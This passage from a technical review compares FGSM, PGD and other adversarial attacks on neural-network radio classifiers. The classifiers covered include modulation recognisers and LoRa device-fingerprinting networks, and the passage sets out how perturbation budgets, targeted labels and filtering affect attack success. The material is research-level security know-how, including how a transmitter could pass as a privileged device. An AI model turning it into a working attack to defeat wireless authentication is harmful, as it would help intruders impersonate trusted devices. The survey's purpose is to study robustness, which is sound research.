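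Yuan and Sahay ran a similar test on Wi-Fi fingerprinting, where a network sorts transmitters into trusted and untrusted. The transmitter computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on the intended receiver's I/Q network, and an eavesdropper tried to classify the altered signal. When the eavesdropper used I/Q samples, its accuracy fell from about 88% to as low as 20% under PGD. When it used a spectrogram, its accuracy fell to 60% if its network had the same basic design as the receiver's, and to about 80% if the design differed. Under attack, spectrograms also gave accuracy up to 60 percentage points higher than Fourier coefficients and up to 31 points higher than amplitude and phase.

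Their explanation is that the perturbations in their data fell mainly in the high or low frequency bins, while the spectrogram network relied on the middle ones. Their theorem shows that little of the perturbation leaks into the middle if the STFT window is a smooth Gaussian curve. However, the window they print starts abruptly at its peak, which causes far more leakage than the theorem allows. The measured accuracies are therefore better evidence than the proof. Those accuracies also depend on the transmitter not accounting for the spectrogram, since a transmitter that did could backpropagate through it.

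### Keeping the perturbation inside the signal's band

Any perturbation of raw I/Q samples is itself a possible signal, but the receiver's filter may remove it. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024) found in *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models* that at least 22% of the energy of FGSM and PGD perturbations on RML2016.10a lay outside the signal's band. Their alternative takes signed gradient steps on Fourier coefficients, keeps only the 31 of 128 that lie in the band, and converts the result to I/Q values with an inverse DFT. This reduced the share of energy outside the band to 1.7%.

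The restriction slowed the attack but did not weaken it. At the same limit on each I/Q value, 100 steps left an accuracy of 15.9%, compared with 17.7% for 30 steps of ordinary PGD. The update as printed raises the network's confidence in the correct label, so anyone reproducing the method should reverse its sign.

Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, limit the perturbation in time as well. At each PGD step they multiply the gradient by the filter's frequency response before taking its sign. Afterwards they keep the perturbation only at the samples that matter most to the classifier, according to a heatmap computed from the network's gradients. They tested non-targeted attacks on 26 modulation schemes at an SNR of 18 dB and a PSR of −20 dB, with and without a filter that passed 135 kHz of the 200 kHz sampled:

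| Attack | Success without filter | Success after filter | Perturbation power lost, relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 91.9% | 41.1% | 1.59 dB |
| PGD | 97.7% | 44.6% | 1.38 dB |
| PGD limited in time and frequency | 92.8% | 90.2% | 0.27 dB |

A perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would lose 1.7 dB in this filter, so the FGSM perturbation had a nearly flat spectrum. Such a small loss of power would not normally halve the success rate, so the filter probably removed components the attack depended on.

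The limits are not exact, because taking signs and truncating the perturbation in time both put some energy back outside the band. The loss of 0.27 dB suggests that the amount was small. The comparison also favours the new method, which had the filter's response while ordinary PGD did not. A fairer baseline would be PGD that attacks the filter and the network together, using the chain rule, which is possible because a filter is differentiable.

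## FGSM against PGD when any error will do

If the attacker knows the network and any wrong label is enough, PGD does more damage than FGSM in almost every published test on radio signals. The main exception is Bao and colleagues' test on power amplifiers, in which short steps may have weakened the iterated attacks. PGD's advantage ranges from about 2 to 18 percentage points, and much of this variation comes from differences in the perturbation budget.

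### Modulation classifiers on RML2016.10a

In an early comparison, published in 2020, Lin and colleagues trained a modified VT-CNN2 on 9,000 RML2016.10a examples at each SNR, kept the other 2,000 for testing, and attacked the network with FGSM, BIM, PGD and MIM. As they raised ε, accuracy fell quickly, then more slowly, then levelled off. At ε = 0.001 it was down by 50%. At low SNR this can only mean half of the original accuracy, because the original accuracy is below 50%. Hwang, Choi and Hwang, in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning-Based Automatic Modulation Classification in Wireless Communication*, measured 31% accuracy at −8 dB for their own version of VT-CNN2 when it was not under attack.

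Lin and colleagues tested two budgets across the range of SNRs, ε = 0.001 and ε = 0.002, and the iterated attacks were stronger than FGSM at both. Averaged over 11 SNRs, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower under the iterated attacks than under FGSM. The gap was clearest above 0 dB, where accuracy without an attack was higher and so could fall further. MIM did slightly better than PGD, and PGD slightly better than BIM. All three lost their advantage over FGSM when Lin and colleagues computed the perturbations on a substitute network.

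An ε of 0.001 is larger than it sounds, because the values in RML2016.10a are themselves very small. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, found that ε = 0.002 gives a PSR of about −10 dB on this dataset. By the conversion formula for FGSM, this means the signal's average power per complex sample is about 0.00008, roughly a hundredth of what O'Shea and West's description of unit energy implies. O'Shea and West probably scaled each example so that the absolute values of its complex samples, rather than their squares, add up to one. That would give a power of about 0.00006 for a signal of constant amplitude and 0.00008 for a noise-like one. It would also explain the mismatch between the stated limits and the measured power in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*. On this scale, Lin and colleagues' two budgets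 correspond to PSRs of about −16 and −10 dB.

Zhang and colleagues attacked VT-CNN2 with budgets from ε = 0.00025 to ε = 0.005, or about −28 to −2 dB. At the smallest budget, PGD and FGSM had similar effects. As the budget increased, PGD's advantage over FGSM grew until ε reached 0.001, then shrank.

Their step size may have contributed to the shrinking. They plotted accuracy against ε at an SNR of 16 dB using α = 0.01, which is at least twice every budget they tested. The first step from the clean signal therefore overshoots the limit everywhere, and the projection brings every value back to +ε or −ε, which is the FGSM perturbation. Each later step can only leave a value where it is or flip it to the opposite limit. Both perturbations have the same size everywhere, so the comparison is fair in power, but this version of PGD can never make a smaller change. In the earlier invented example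 with a curved loss, where the best change to the Q value was 0.04, it would switch between +0.1 and −0.1 and never change the label. Smaller steps might have kept PGD further ahead at the larger budgets.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues varied α from 0.001 to 0.005 with ε fixed at 0.0025. When α was close to ε, the second iteration made a visible difference, but iterations after the first few made little. An attacker who can compute only two or three gradients may therefore get much of PGD's benefit, at least on this small network.

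*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) compares the methods on transformers, networks that learn how much weight to give each part of the input when processing the others. It limits total power, so the single-step attack is FGM. The test used 1,000 signals at an SNR of 10 dB and PNRs from −30 to −10 dB (PSRs from −40 to −20 dB). PGD caused more errors than FGM over this range. At −20 dB, an ordinarily trained transformer kept an accuracy of about 55% under FGM and 37% under PGD. These two figures were calculated by taking the accuracy the paper gives for a hardened transformer and subtracting its lead over the ordinary one in percentage points.

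The gap of about 18 points is more notable because the single-step attack was unusually strong. It tried a full-power step toward each wrong class in turn, up to ten in all, and stopped as soon as the label changed. PGD followed only the gradient of the loss on the true label, but it rescaled the perturbation to the full allowed length after every step. Even its first iteration therefore used all the available power, and later iterations changed only the perturbation's direction. This design avoids the shortage of steps that may have affected Bao and colleagues' test.

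Accuracy under attack differs more between studies than between FGSM and PGD. Flowers and colleagues found that FGSM at a PSR of −10 dB reduced the accuracy of their version of VT-CNN2 to below 9.1%. Zhang and colleagues report about 40% for their version at the same PSR, with added channel noise as strong as the perturbation. The network used by Flowers and colleagues had longer filters and rescaled its inputs, and either difference could affect the result. An FGSM result from one paper therefore can't serve as the baseline for a PGD result from another, even when both papers use the same dataset, PSR and network name.

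### Which modulations give way first

FGSM's average success rate over 11 modulation schemes hides large differences between them. Lin and colleagues measured the rate for each scheme at SNRs of 2, 10 and 18 dB, counting only signals that the network had classified correctly before the attack. It never exceeded 40% for AM-SSB, PAM4 and GFSK, but was always at least 60% for QAM16, QAM64 and WBFM.

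They connect this to confidence, which they define as the average probability the network assigns to the correct class on clean signals it classifies correctly. Schemes with high confidence tended to resist the attack, although the pattern was weaker at high SNR. The text lists BPSK among both the high-confidence and the low-confidence schemes, so it is unclear whether BPSK fits the pattern.

The connection follows partly from the geometry of the logits. With two classes, a probability of 0.9 for the true class means that its logit leads by 2.2, and a probability of 0.6 means a lead of only 0.4. If the gradients are equally steep, the more confident signal needs a perturbation about 5.4 times as large, or about 15 dB more power. But steepness generally varies, and a network can be very confident about a signal whose logits change quickly. At high SNR, confidence is close to one for many schemes,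 so most of the differences in the perturbation needed come from steepness, which may be why the pattern weakens there.

*A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* gives another example of a resistant scheme. 2FSK, one of the six waveform classes it covers, switches between two frequencies and remained easy to classify even at ε = 0.3. The paper suggests that 2FSK's constant amplitude makes it stand out from the other classes. However, the breakdown by class uses the FGSM variant that preserves phase, and FSK carries its information in how the phase changes over time. 2FSK may therefore resist only this variant, and an ordinary FGSM or PGD attack could do better.

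Neither study breaks PGD's lead down by modulation, so it remains open whether iteration helps more against the resistant schemes or the fragile ones.

### Protocol classifiers and DeepFool

Zhang and colleagues also attacked networks that identify a signal's protocol as Wi-Fi, LTE or 5G. They simulated 15,000 examples of 512 complex samples each at an SNR of 15 dB and trained three recurrent networks and one convolutional network. Recurrent networks process the samples in order and carry information from one step to the next.

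The convolutional network was the most accurate on clean signals, at 97% compared with about 91% for the recurrent ones. FGSM reduced its accuracy more, and once ε exceeded 0.1 it was the least accurate of the four. The accuracy of all four levelled off above ε = 0.2. These budgets are much larger than the ones for RML2016.10a because the protocol signals have much larger values. A PSR of −10 dB corresponds to ε = 0.25 for the protocol signals and ε = 0.002 for RML2016.10a.

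Zhang and colleagues compared PGD with FGSM on one of the recurrent networks. They first fixed ε at 0.15 and tried step sizes α of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The smallest step left the lowest accuracy after ten iterations, and increasing it from 0.2 to 0.3 did not strengthen the attack. With α = 0.1, PGD was stronger than FGSM at budgets from ε = 0.05 to ε = 0.3, or about −24 to −8 dB.

Zhang and colleagues also tested DeepFool, which has no fixed budget. It steps repeatedly toward the nearest boundary and stops as soon as the label changes. DeepFool reduced the accuracy of the protocol classifier to 8.13%. FGSM with ε = 0.2, the setting closest to DeepFool in average power, reduced it to 12.82%. DeepFool remained stronger when they raised ε to 0.25. On VT-CNN2, it lowered accuracy more than either FGSM or PGD with ε = 0.001.

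DeepFool has an advantage in such comparisons because it can use little power on fragile signals and more on resistant ones, whereas FGSM uses the same power on all of them. But DeepFool moves a signal away from the label the network gives it, so if that label is already wrong, the move can correct it. The recurrent networks misclassified about 9% of clean signals. Accidental corrections could therefore account for nearly all of the remaining 8.13%, and DeepFool may have changed almost every initially correct label.

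Hwang and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack on VT-CNN2, but did not test PGD. Averaged over all SNRs in RML2016.10a, clean accuracy was 54.0%. DeepFool reduced it to 10.8%, FGSM to 17.6%, and the Carlini–Wagner attack only to 29.4%. The Carlini–Wagner attack is usually among the strongest, so its settings probably explain the weak result. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a penalty for failing to change the label. Hwang and colleagues set the constant to 0.0001, which gives the penalty little weight, and allowed only 30 steps.

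Their FGSM budget was ε = 0.005, the same number as the largest budget Zhang and colleagues used on this dataset, but they applied it to inputs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the rescaling puts zero signal near 0.5, a simple power calculation counts that constant offset as signal and gives a PSR near −40 dB, however weak the waveform is. A researcher would have to subtract the offset before comparing this result with others. For signals at an SNR of 0 dB or more, FGSM reduced accuracy from about 79% to 31%.

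### Stronger classifiers and longer inputs

Wen and colleagues made one of the cleanest comparisons because they fixed the PSR at −20 dB for every attack on raw I/Q samples. Their classifier for 26 modulation schemes was ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network trained on examples of 1,024 complex samples with an SNR of at least 10 dB. The success rates given earlier for unfiltered signals, 91.9% for FGSM and 97.7% for PGD with ten iterations, cover only signals that the network classified correctly before the attack.

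Two other attacks at the same power did no better than PGD. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack built on PGD reached 97.0%, and an attack designed to use minimal power reached 92.6%. So with reasonable settings, the Carlini–Wagner attack comes close to PGD, unlike in Hwang and colleagues' test.

FGSM was much more successful here than FGM was on the transformer, where FGM changed fewer than half of the labels at the same PSR. The longer input is one likely reason, consistent with Flowers and colleagues' test of input length. The number of classes may also matter, since several of the 26 schemes are closely related, such as 128QAM and 256QAM. The two tests also differ in network, SNR and channel, so comparing them cannot separate these causes.

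Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic attacked a classifier for six waveform classes, also with 1,024 complex samples per example. It classified every clean signal correctly, but PGD with ε = 0.1 reduced its accuracy to about 33%, twice what guessing would achieve. If their normalisation gives the signals an average power of one, this budget is a PSR of about −17 dB. They expect PGD to be the stronger method, and when they passed the attacked signals through an ordinary autoencoder before classification, accuracy was 84% under FGSM and 54% under PGD.

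### Ten LoRa transmitters

Ma and colleagues compared the attacks on recordings of real devices, in 2023 and again in 2025. Their testbed has ten LoRa transmitters (five LoPy4 boards and five Dragino SX1276 shields), all with the same carrier frequency and bandwidth, and a USRP N210 receiver in an office. In both papers the attacker perturbs the channel-independent spectrogram.

They tested three types of network: a convolutional network and two recurrent ones, a long short-term memory (LSTM) network and a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network. The recurrent designs, with two layers of 256 units each, were the same in both papers. The convolutional network and the data changed:

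| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Packets per device | 1,000 | 36,000, over four days |
| Convolutional layers | 3 | 5, with skip connections |
| Accuracy without attack | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| PSR of the attacks below | −40 dB | −54 dB |
| FGSM success | 92.7% | 87.2% |
| PGD success | 94.6% | 96.2% |

The last five rows describe the convolutional network. Skip connections let a layer's input bypass that layer and join its output. In both papers, Gaussian noise with the same power as the perturbations had almost no effect, so the networks were vulnerable only to perturbations in particular directions.

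PGD's lead was 1.9 percentage points in the first paper and 9.0 in the second. Ma and colleagues set aside 10% of the packets, or 1,000, for testing, so the 1.9-point lead amounts to only 19 packets.

The power that the attacks needed changed more. In 2025, PGD did slightly better than before with 14 dB less power, a factor of 25. PGD's settings cannot be the whole explanation, because FGSM, which has no step size or iteration count to tune, also succeeded on most packets at −54 dB. Both papers also measure the PSR on the same kind of spectrogram. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the network, the recordings and the training.

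The new convolutional design may well have contributed, but the results for the recurrent networks suggest that it was not the only cause. In the 2023 paper, at a PSR of −40 dB and with noise added to lower the SNR to 50 dB, FGSM succeeded against the GRU network on 39.6% of packets and PGD on 42.2%. Success fell as the SNR rose, and the original recordings had an SNR of about 70 dB. In the 2025 paper, both attacks came close to 100% on the GRU and LSTM networks at the same PSR. The GRU network's architecture had not changed, so something in the data or the training must have made it more fragile.

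Several differences between the papers could explain the drop from −40 to −54 dB. The second training set was 36 times as large and covered four days. The second paper describes the SNR as high but gives no number, and a lower SNR than in the first would have made the attacks easier. Separating these effects would require training the old and new networks on both sets of recordings. Until someone does that, the drop cannot be attributed to better attacks.

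The first paper's test with added noise supports the same conclusion. On the GRU network, PGD's success rate rose from 42.2% at an SNR of 50 dB to 91.3% at 20 dB, with the PSR still at −40 dB. FGSM reached 87.7% at 32 dB. The success rate includes errors caused by the added noise alone, which may account for part of the rise. Ma and colleagues nevertheless found that PGD succeeded more often than FGSM at every SNR.

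In the 2025 paper, Ma and colleagues report that success rises with the PSR, but two of their PGD results against the convolutional network show the reverse. The success rate was 94.8% (an accuracy of 5.2%) at −30 dB and 96.2% at −54 dB, where the perturbation had far less power. Different test packets or a step size unsuited to one of the budgets could explain the reversal. The gap is small, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of one or two percentage points between high success rates.

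### How the lead depends on the budget

The following table gives the main comparisons. For the transformer, the success rate is one minus the accuracy.

| Study | Task and network | Input perturbed | Budget | FGSM or FGM | PGD | PGD's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 11 modulations, VT-CNN2 | I/Q | ε = 0.001 and 0.002 per value | – | – | about 10 points on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | 11 modulations, VT-CNN2 | I/Q | ε = 0.00025 to 0.005 per value | – | – | largest at ε = 0.001 |
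| Wen and colleagues | 26 modulations, ResNet18 | I/Q | PSR of −20 dB | 91.9% | 97.7% | 5.8 points |
| *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* | 11 modulations, transformer | I/Q | PSR of −20 dB, total power | about 45% | about 63% | about 18 points |
| Ma and colleagues, 2023 | 10 devices, convolutional | Spectrogram | PSR of −40 dB on the spectrogram | 92.7% | 94.6% | 1.9 points |
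| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | 10 devices, convolutional | Spectrogram | PSR of −54 dB on the spectrogram | 87.2% | 96.2% | 9.0 points |

The budgets for the two spectrogram rows are on a different scale from the others, so comparing them does not show that device classifiers can be fooled with less radio power. Within each row, both attacks are tested on the same network with the same budget.

PGD's lead is largest where FGSM succeeds on about half of the signals and smallest where FGSM already succeeds on more than 90%. This pattern can be explained by assuming that each signal has a threshold for each attack, the smallest budget at which that attack changes the signal's label. PGD's lead at a given budget is then the share of signals with a PGD threshold below the budget and an FGSM threshold above it. This share is large only at intermediate budgets, because almost every signal has both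 thresholds above a tiny budget and both below a very large one.

For an invented example, let the thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 dB, centred on a PSR of −18 dB for PGD and −15 dB for FGSM:

| PSR | FGSM success | PGD success | PGD's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 dB | 0.6% | 2.3% | 1.7 |
| −24 dB | 6.7% | 15.9% | 9.2 |
| −18 dB | 30.9% | 50.0% | 19.1 |
| −12 dB | 69.1% | 84.1% | 15.0 |
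| −6 dB | 93.3% | 97.7% | 4.4 |
| 0 dB | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.5 |

PGD needs 3 dB less power than FGSM in every row, yet its lead varies from half a point to 19 points. With real networks, the lead at small budgets is probably smaller than the model predicts. Over a short distance the loss is almost linear, so the gradient hardly changes and FGSM's single step is close to the best one. Zhang and colleagues' results on VT-CNN2 follow this pattern, as the two attacks have similar effects at about −28 dB and differ most at about −16 dB.

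Under the model, a signal stays misclassified once the budget passes its threshold. This is not always true with FGSM, as shown by the QAM16 signal that a stronger perturbation pushed back toward its correct label. If this happens to many signals, FGSM's success rate can fall at large budgets and PGD's lead can widen again.

When both attacks succeed on most signals, failure rates show the difference between them more clearly than success rates do. In Wen and colleagues' test, FGSM failed on 8.1% of signals and PGD on 2.4%, so FGSM failed about 3.4 times as often. The ratio is about the same in Ma and colleagues' 2025 test, where the rates were 12.8% and 3.8%, although the gap is 9.0 percentage points instead of 5.7. In Ma and colleagues' 2023 test, the ratio is only about 1.4. A full comparison would plot the success rates of both attacks over the whole range of budgets to show how much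 less power PGD needs to match FGSM.

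## How much more a chosen label costs

Ma and colleagues ran non-targeted and targeted attacks on the same fingerprinting networks. Forcing a chosen label took at least 15 dB more perturbation power than causing any error in their 2023 tests, and at least 29 dB more in their 2025 tests. Other studies suggest that the extra power needed depends heavily on the signal's original label and the label the attacker wants.

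### One target among ten LoRa devices

In both papers, Ma and colleagues arbitrarily chose Device 7 as the target and attacked their convolutional network with PGD. The table compares these results with those of non-targeted PGD on the same network.

| Paper | PSR | Goal | Success rate | Other devices' packets labelled Device 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −40 dB | Any wrong label | 94.6% | |
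| 2023 | −35 dB | Any wrong label | 98.6% | |
| 2023 | −30 dB | Device 7 | 36.1% | 29.0% |
| 2023 | −25 dB | Device 7 | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| 2025 | −54 dB | Any wrong label | 96.2% | |
| 2025 | −30 dB | Any wrong label | 94.8% | |
| 2025 | −30 dB | Device 7 | 21.3% | 12.6% |
| 2025 | −25 dB | Device 7 | 71.6% | 68.4% |
| 2025 | −5 dB | Device 7 | 98.9% | 98.8% |

The last column excludes Device 7's own packets, using the correction given earlier. This correction assumes that those packets all keep their label, which is reasonable because the attack pushes them further toward it. The 2023 test set had 100 packets per device, so a success rate of 36.1% means 361 packets, about 261 of them from the other nine devices.

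The clearest comparison is at −30 dB in the 2025 paper, where both attacks had the same power. The non-targeted attack caused errors on 94.8% of packets, while the targeted attack made the classifier label only 12.6% of the other devices' packets as Device 7, the chosen label. Ma and colleagues describe the non-targeted errors as dispersed across all labels. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the classifier would have labeled about 10.5% of the other devices' packets as Device 7 under the non-targeted attack too, so targeting would have added only about two percentage points.

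Raising the PSR by another 5 dB increased the share of other devices' packets labelled Device 7 from 12.6% to 68.4% in the 2025 paper and from 29.0% to 92.4% in the 2023 paper. A targeted success rate at a single PSR can therefore make an attack look useless or almost completely successful, depending on the PSR tested.

The extra power a targeted attack needs can be estimated by comparing the two attacks' budgets at similar success rates. In 2023, the non-targeted attack reached 94.6% at −40 dB, and the targeted attack fell just short of that rate at −25 dB, so the difference is at least 15 dB. In 2025, the non-targeted attack reached 96.2% at −54 dB. The targeted attack reached 71.6% at −25 dB and passed 96.2% between −25 and −5 dB, so the difference is between 29 and 49 dB. These estimates assume that targeted success keeps rising with the budget. They also apply to changes in the channel-independent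 spectrogram, so the difference in transmitted power could be larger or smaller.

The later paper's network misclassified most packets with 14 dB less perturbation power than the earlier paper's network, yet at −25 dB it assigned the target label, Device 7, to fewer packets. A network's resistance to non-targeted attacks is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to targeted ones. The nearest decision boundary can move closer to a signal while the region of one particular label moves farther away.

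Device 7 might be an unusually easy or hard target, so Ma and colleagues also made each device the target in turn, for all three types of network. They conclude that PGD can make a network label most devices as any device the attacker chooses, including the most privileged one. But they ran this test at −5 dB, where the perturbation has almost a third of the spectrogram's power. If typical spectrogram entries are around 10 dB, the changes are about 5.6 dB. Perturbations this large may have removed most of the differences between targets.

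Some differences between targets still remained. In the 2023 paper, the convolutional network labelled 80% of Device 6's packets as Device 5 when Device 5 was the target, while the average for Device 7 as the target was 92.4% with only a hundredth of the power. In the 2025 paper, the corresponding network labelled 85% of Device 1's packets as Device 3, although at the same PSR the attack could get nearly every packet labelled as Device 7. These are single examples, but they show that an attacker may find one device much harder to impersonate than another.

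All of the attacked packets came from the ten devices that the network had learned to recognise, so the tests show one authorised device passing as another. An intruder with an unfamiliar transmitter would start from a signal unlike any of the ten, and could need a larger or smaller perturbation to pass as one of them.

### Some pairs are harder than others

Bao and colleagues tested targeted BIM attacks on signals from their eight power amplifiers, using 200 signals per amplifier. In one test, they used PA2 as the target label for every signal, at SNRs of 0 and 15 dB. The attack was stronger at the higher SNR and at the higher perturbation level.

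In another test, Bao and colleagues raised the level from 0.001 to 0.002, a 6 dB increase in power, and the average success rate rose by about 30 percentage points. PA1's rate rose by more than that, while PA7's hardly changed. They attribute PA7's resistance to a stable signal structure that withstands noise well. If they again aimed at PA2, PA7 may also have resisted because it lies far from PA2, and another target could have been easier to reach.

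In the two runs on PA2 signals described earlier, reaching PA4 took nine times the amplitude of the first error, while reaching PA3 took no more than the first error in its own run. But if both runs used the same signal, the PA4 run shows that a much smaller amplitude was enough to cause an error. Compared with that amplitude, PA3 needed as much extra as PA4.

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks*, tested far more pairs. They ran targeted PGD on all 552 combinations of a source and a different target among 24 modulation schemes. Without an attack, their ResNet classifier averaged 82.5% accuracy at SNRs above 10 dB. BPSK was among the easiest schemes to move signals out of, and 16PSK was among the easiest to move them into.

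Part of this pattern may exist without any attack, because A(s, t) includes signals that the network would have labelled t anyway. Closely related schemes would then look like easy pairs even if the perturbation did nothing. Subtracting the same table computed on clean signals would isolate the effect of the attack.

The attack settings may also have limited PGD. Sandler and colleagues took 50 steps of size 0.05 with a limit on ‖v‖₂, so the perturbation could move at most 2.5 from its starting point. Their universal perturbation example uses a limit of 8. If targeted PGD had the same limit and started from the clean signal, it could use less than a tenth of the allowed power. More steps might have been enough for some of the pairs that looked hard.

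Universal perturbations were far less effective for targeted attacks. Sandler and colleagues optimised two kinds for each of the 24 targets, one meant to work on every signal and the other on every signal of one source class. Whatever the target, the perturbations pushed signals toward the same few labels, mainly AM-DSB-SC (amplitude modulation with the carrier removed) and, to a lesser extent, 128QAM.

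As with the LoRa devices, such a collapse can still score well as a non-targeted attack. But if every signal were classified as AM-DSB-SC, an attacker who wanted any of the other 23 labels would never succeed. Sandler and colleagues report finding no fast substitute for computing a targeted perturbation separately for each signal.

### Within and between modulation families

Engineers design modulation schemes in families, which can help predict which labels will be hard to reach. Wong and colleagues divide the schemes into analog and digital, then divide the digital ones by whether they carry symbols in frequency (FSK), phase (PSK), or both phase and amplitude (QAM). They expect a network to learn these groups, and so to confuse one analog scheme with another more easily than with a digital one.

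According to Wong and colleagues' survey, Bair and colleagues' 2019 paper *On the Limitations of Targeted Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning Enabled Modulation Recognition* used the momentum iterative method to compare the power needed for different pairs of source and target labels. Moving a signal to a label in another modulation family took more power than moving it to a label in its own.

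The BPSK signal that Flowers and colleagues followed fits this result, since its label stayed among the linear modulations even though any wrong label would have counted as a success. An attacker who wanted the label WBFM would have had to push the signal out of that group. The logit formulas predict the same if related schemes tend to have small logit gaps.

The results for BPSK, however, seem to conflict. In Flowers and colleagues' examples, the BPSK signal needed about 15 dB more power than the QAM16 signal before its label changed at all, but in Sandler and colleagues' table BPSK is one of the easiest sources to move to a chosen label. The difference may arise because the studies used different networks and datasets, and Flowers and colleagues followed only one signal per scheme. Both results may also hold in general, because causing any error is a different task from producing a chosen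 label. QAM16 is similar to QAM64, so it is easy to misclassify, but it may also end up labeled QAM64 when the attacker wants another label. BPSK may need more power before its label changes at all, but then be easier to move to the label the attacker wants.

Wong and colleagues take the role of families as a sign that adversarial attacks exploit something inherent in the signals. However, the perturbations are usually far too weak to turn one scheme into another. An attacker could turn a QPSK signal into a real BPSK signal by removing its Q part, which carries half of its power, but this takes a perturbation with a PSR of −3 dB. Flowers and colleagues' signals changed label at much lower PSRs, about −15 and −30 dB. The family structure in the results could therefore come from how the network arranges its classes, without the perturbed signal acquiring the properties of its new label.

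*Targeted Adversarial Examples Against RF Deep Classifiers* (2019) supports this reading with a test on real protocols. It used the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack on two networks, one that classified simulated BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK signals and one that classified recorded Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and ZigBee signals. When attack strength was limited, both networks misclassified a similar share of signals. The attack on the recorded signals fooled the network but not a classical demodulator, so an ordinary receiver still treats a Wi-Fi signal as Wi-Fi when the network labels it Bluetooth.

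With only three classes, these tests probably understate how much a chosen label costs among 11 or 24 schemes.

### A targeted attack that beat a non-targeted one

One result seems to contradict all of this. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) compared several attacks on VT-CNN2 at an SNR of 10 dB. An attack they call targeted lowered accuracy more than their plain non-targeted attack, which follows the gradient of the loss on the true label.

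Kim and colleagues' targeted attack is a version of Sadeghi and Larsson's Algorithm 1, which accepts any wrong label. They use the algorithm's search to choose a direction, then transmit a perturbation in that direction at full power. Their result therefore doesn't show how much harder it is to force a label chosen in advance.

The rule that a targeted attack needs at least as large a perturbation as a non-targeted one also applies only to the smallest perturbations that succeed. A practical method may find much larger ones. A careful search over target classes can therefore find a smaller perturbation than a poor non-targeted method without contradicting the rule.

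The plain non-targeted attack was handicapped because it chose its direction without accounting for the channel between attacker and receiver. When Kim and colleagues corrected both attacks for the channel in the same way, the non-targeted one did better at most perturbation powers. Their earlier conference paper, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, reports the same advantage.

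Their non-targeted attacks could probably be stronger. The attacker divides the power P_max equally among E steps, so each step has length √(P_max/E). If all the steps point the same way, they add up to √E times the allowed length, or about 3.2 times for ten steps. The algorithm scales the total back only at the end, so it may compute many of its gradients at points outside the budget, where the best direction can differ from the best one inside it. Projecting after each step, as PGD does, would avoid this.

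If a non-targeted attack loses to a targeted one on the same signals, the researcher should look for a weakness in the non-targeted method.

### Where targeted FGSM has been measured

None of these radio studies reports how often targeted FGSM produces a label fixed in advance. Their targeted results all come from other methods:

| Study | Task | Targeted method tested | Non-targeted methods on the same network |
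|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, 2023 | 10 LoRa devices | PGD | FGSM, PGD |
| Ma and colleagues, 2025 | 10 LoRa devices | PGD | FGSM, PGD, universal |
| Bao and colleagues | 8 amplifiers | BIM | FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM |
| Sandler and colleagues | 24 modulations | PGD, universal | PGD, universal |
| Kim and colleagues | 11 modulations | One-step search that accepts any wrong label | Iterated gradient steps |

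Ma and colleagues report targeted results only for PGD, although they give the formula for targeted FGSM in both papers and mention in the conclusion of the first that they studied non-targeted and targeted attacks with both methods. Bao and colleagues also give a formula for targeted FGSM, with a plus sign in front of the step. If the function in the formula is the usual loss on the target label, that sign would move the signal away from the target.

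The measurements of targeted FGSM discussed earlier were on images, where it almost always missed the hardest target even with no limit on the perturbation. An invented example shows how a single step can miss a target at every budget. Suppose a signal has two values, an attacker may change each by at most 0.1, and the logits are

z_true = 6 − 40v₁ + 10v₂

z_rival = 2 + 30v₁ − 20v₂

z_target = 40v₁

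Raising v₁ always helps the attacker. The choice for v₂ is less obvious, because lowering it weakens the true class but strengthens the rival. From the targeted gradient formula, the attack raises v₂ only if the rival's probability is more than half that of the true class. At the clean signal the true class has a probability of 0.98 and the rival only 0.02, so FGSM lowers v₂. PGD starts the same way but can change direction, as this run with steps of 0.025 and no random start shows:

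| Attack | v₁ | v₂ | True | Rival | Target | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 | True |
| FGSM | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 7 | 4 | Rival |
| PGD, 2 steps | 0.05 | −0.05 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2 | Rival |
| PGD, 4 steps | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Rival |
| PGD, 6 steps | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| PGD, 8 steps | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Target |

After two steps the rival class scores higher than the true class, so PGD starts raising v₂ to keep the rival's score down. FGSM cannot make this correction, and a larger ε would not help because the rival's lead over the target keeps growing along FGSM's direction. Non-targeted FGSM takes the same step here and succeeds once ε passes 0.04. Producing the target label requires an ε of at least about 0.082, which is roughly 6 dB more power.

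FGSM fails in this example because the first gradient gives almost no weight to a class that becomes important only later. Curvature plays no part, since the logits are linear. When the target is already the strongest rival, there may be no such class, and one step may do as well as many. PGD's lead over FGSM is therefore likely to be larger when the attacker chooses the label than when any wrong label will do, especially if the target is far from the true class. This is still an inference for radio signals.

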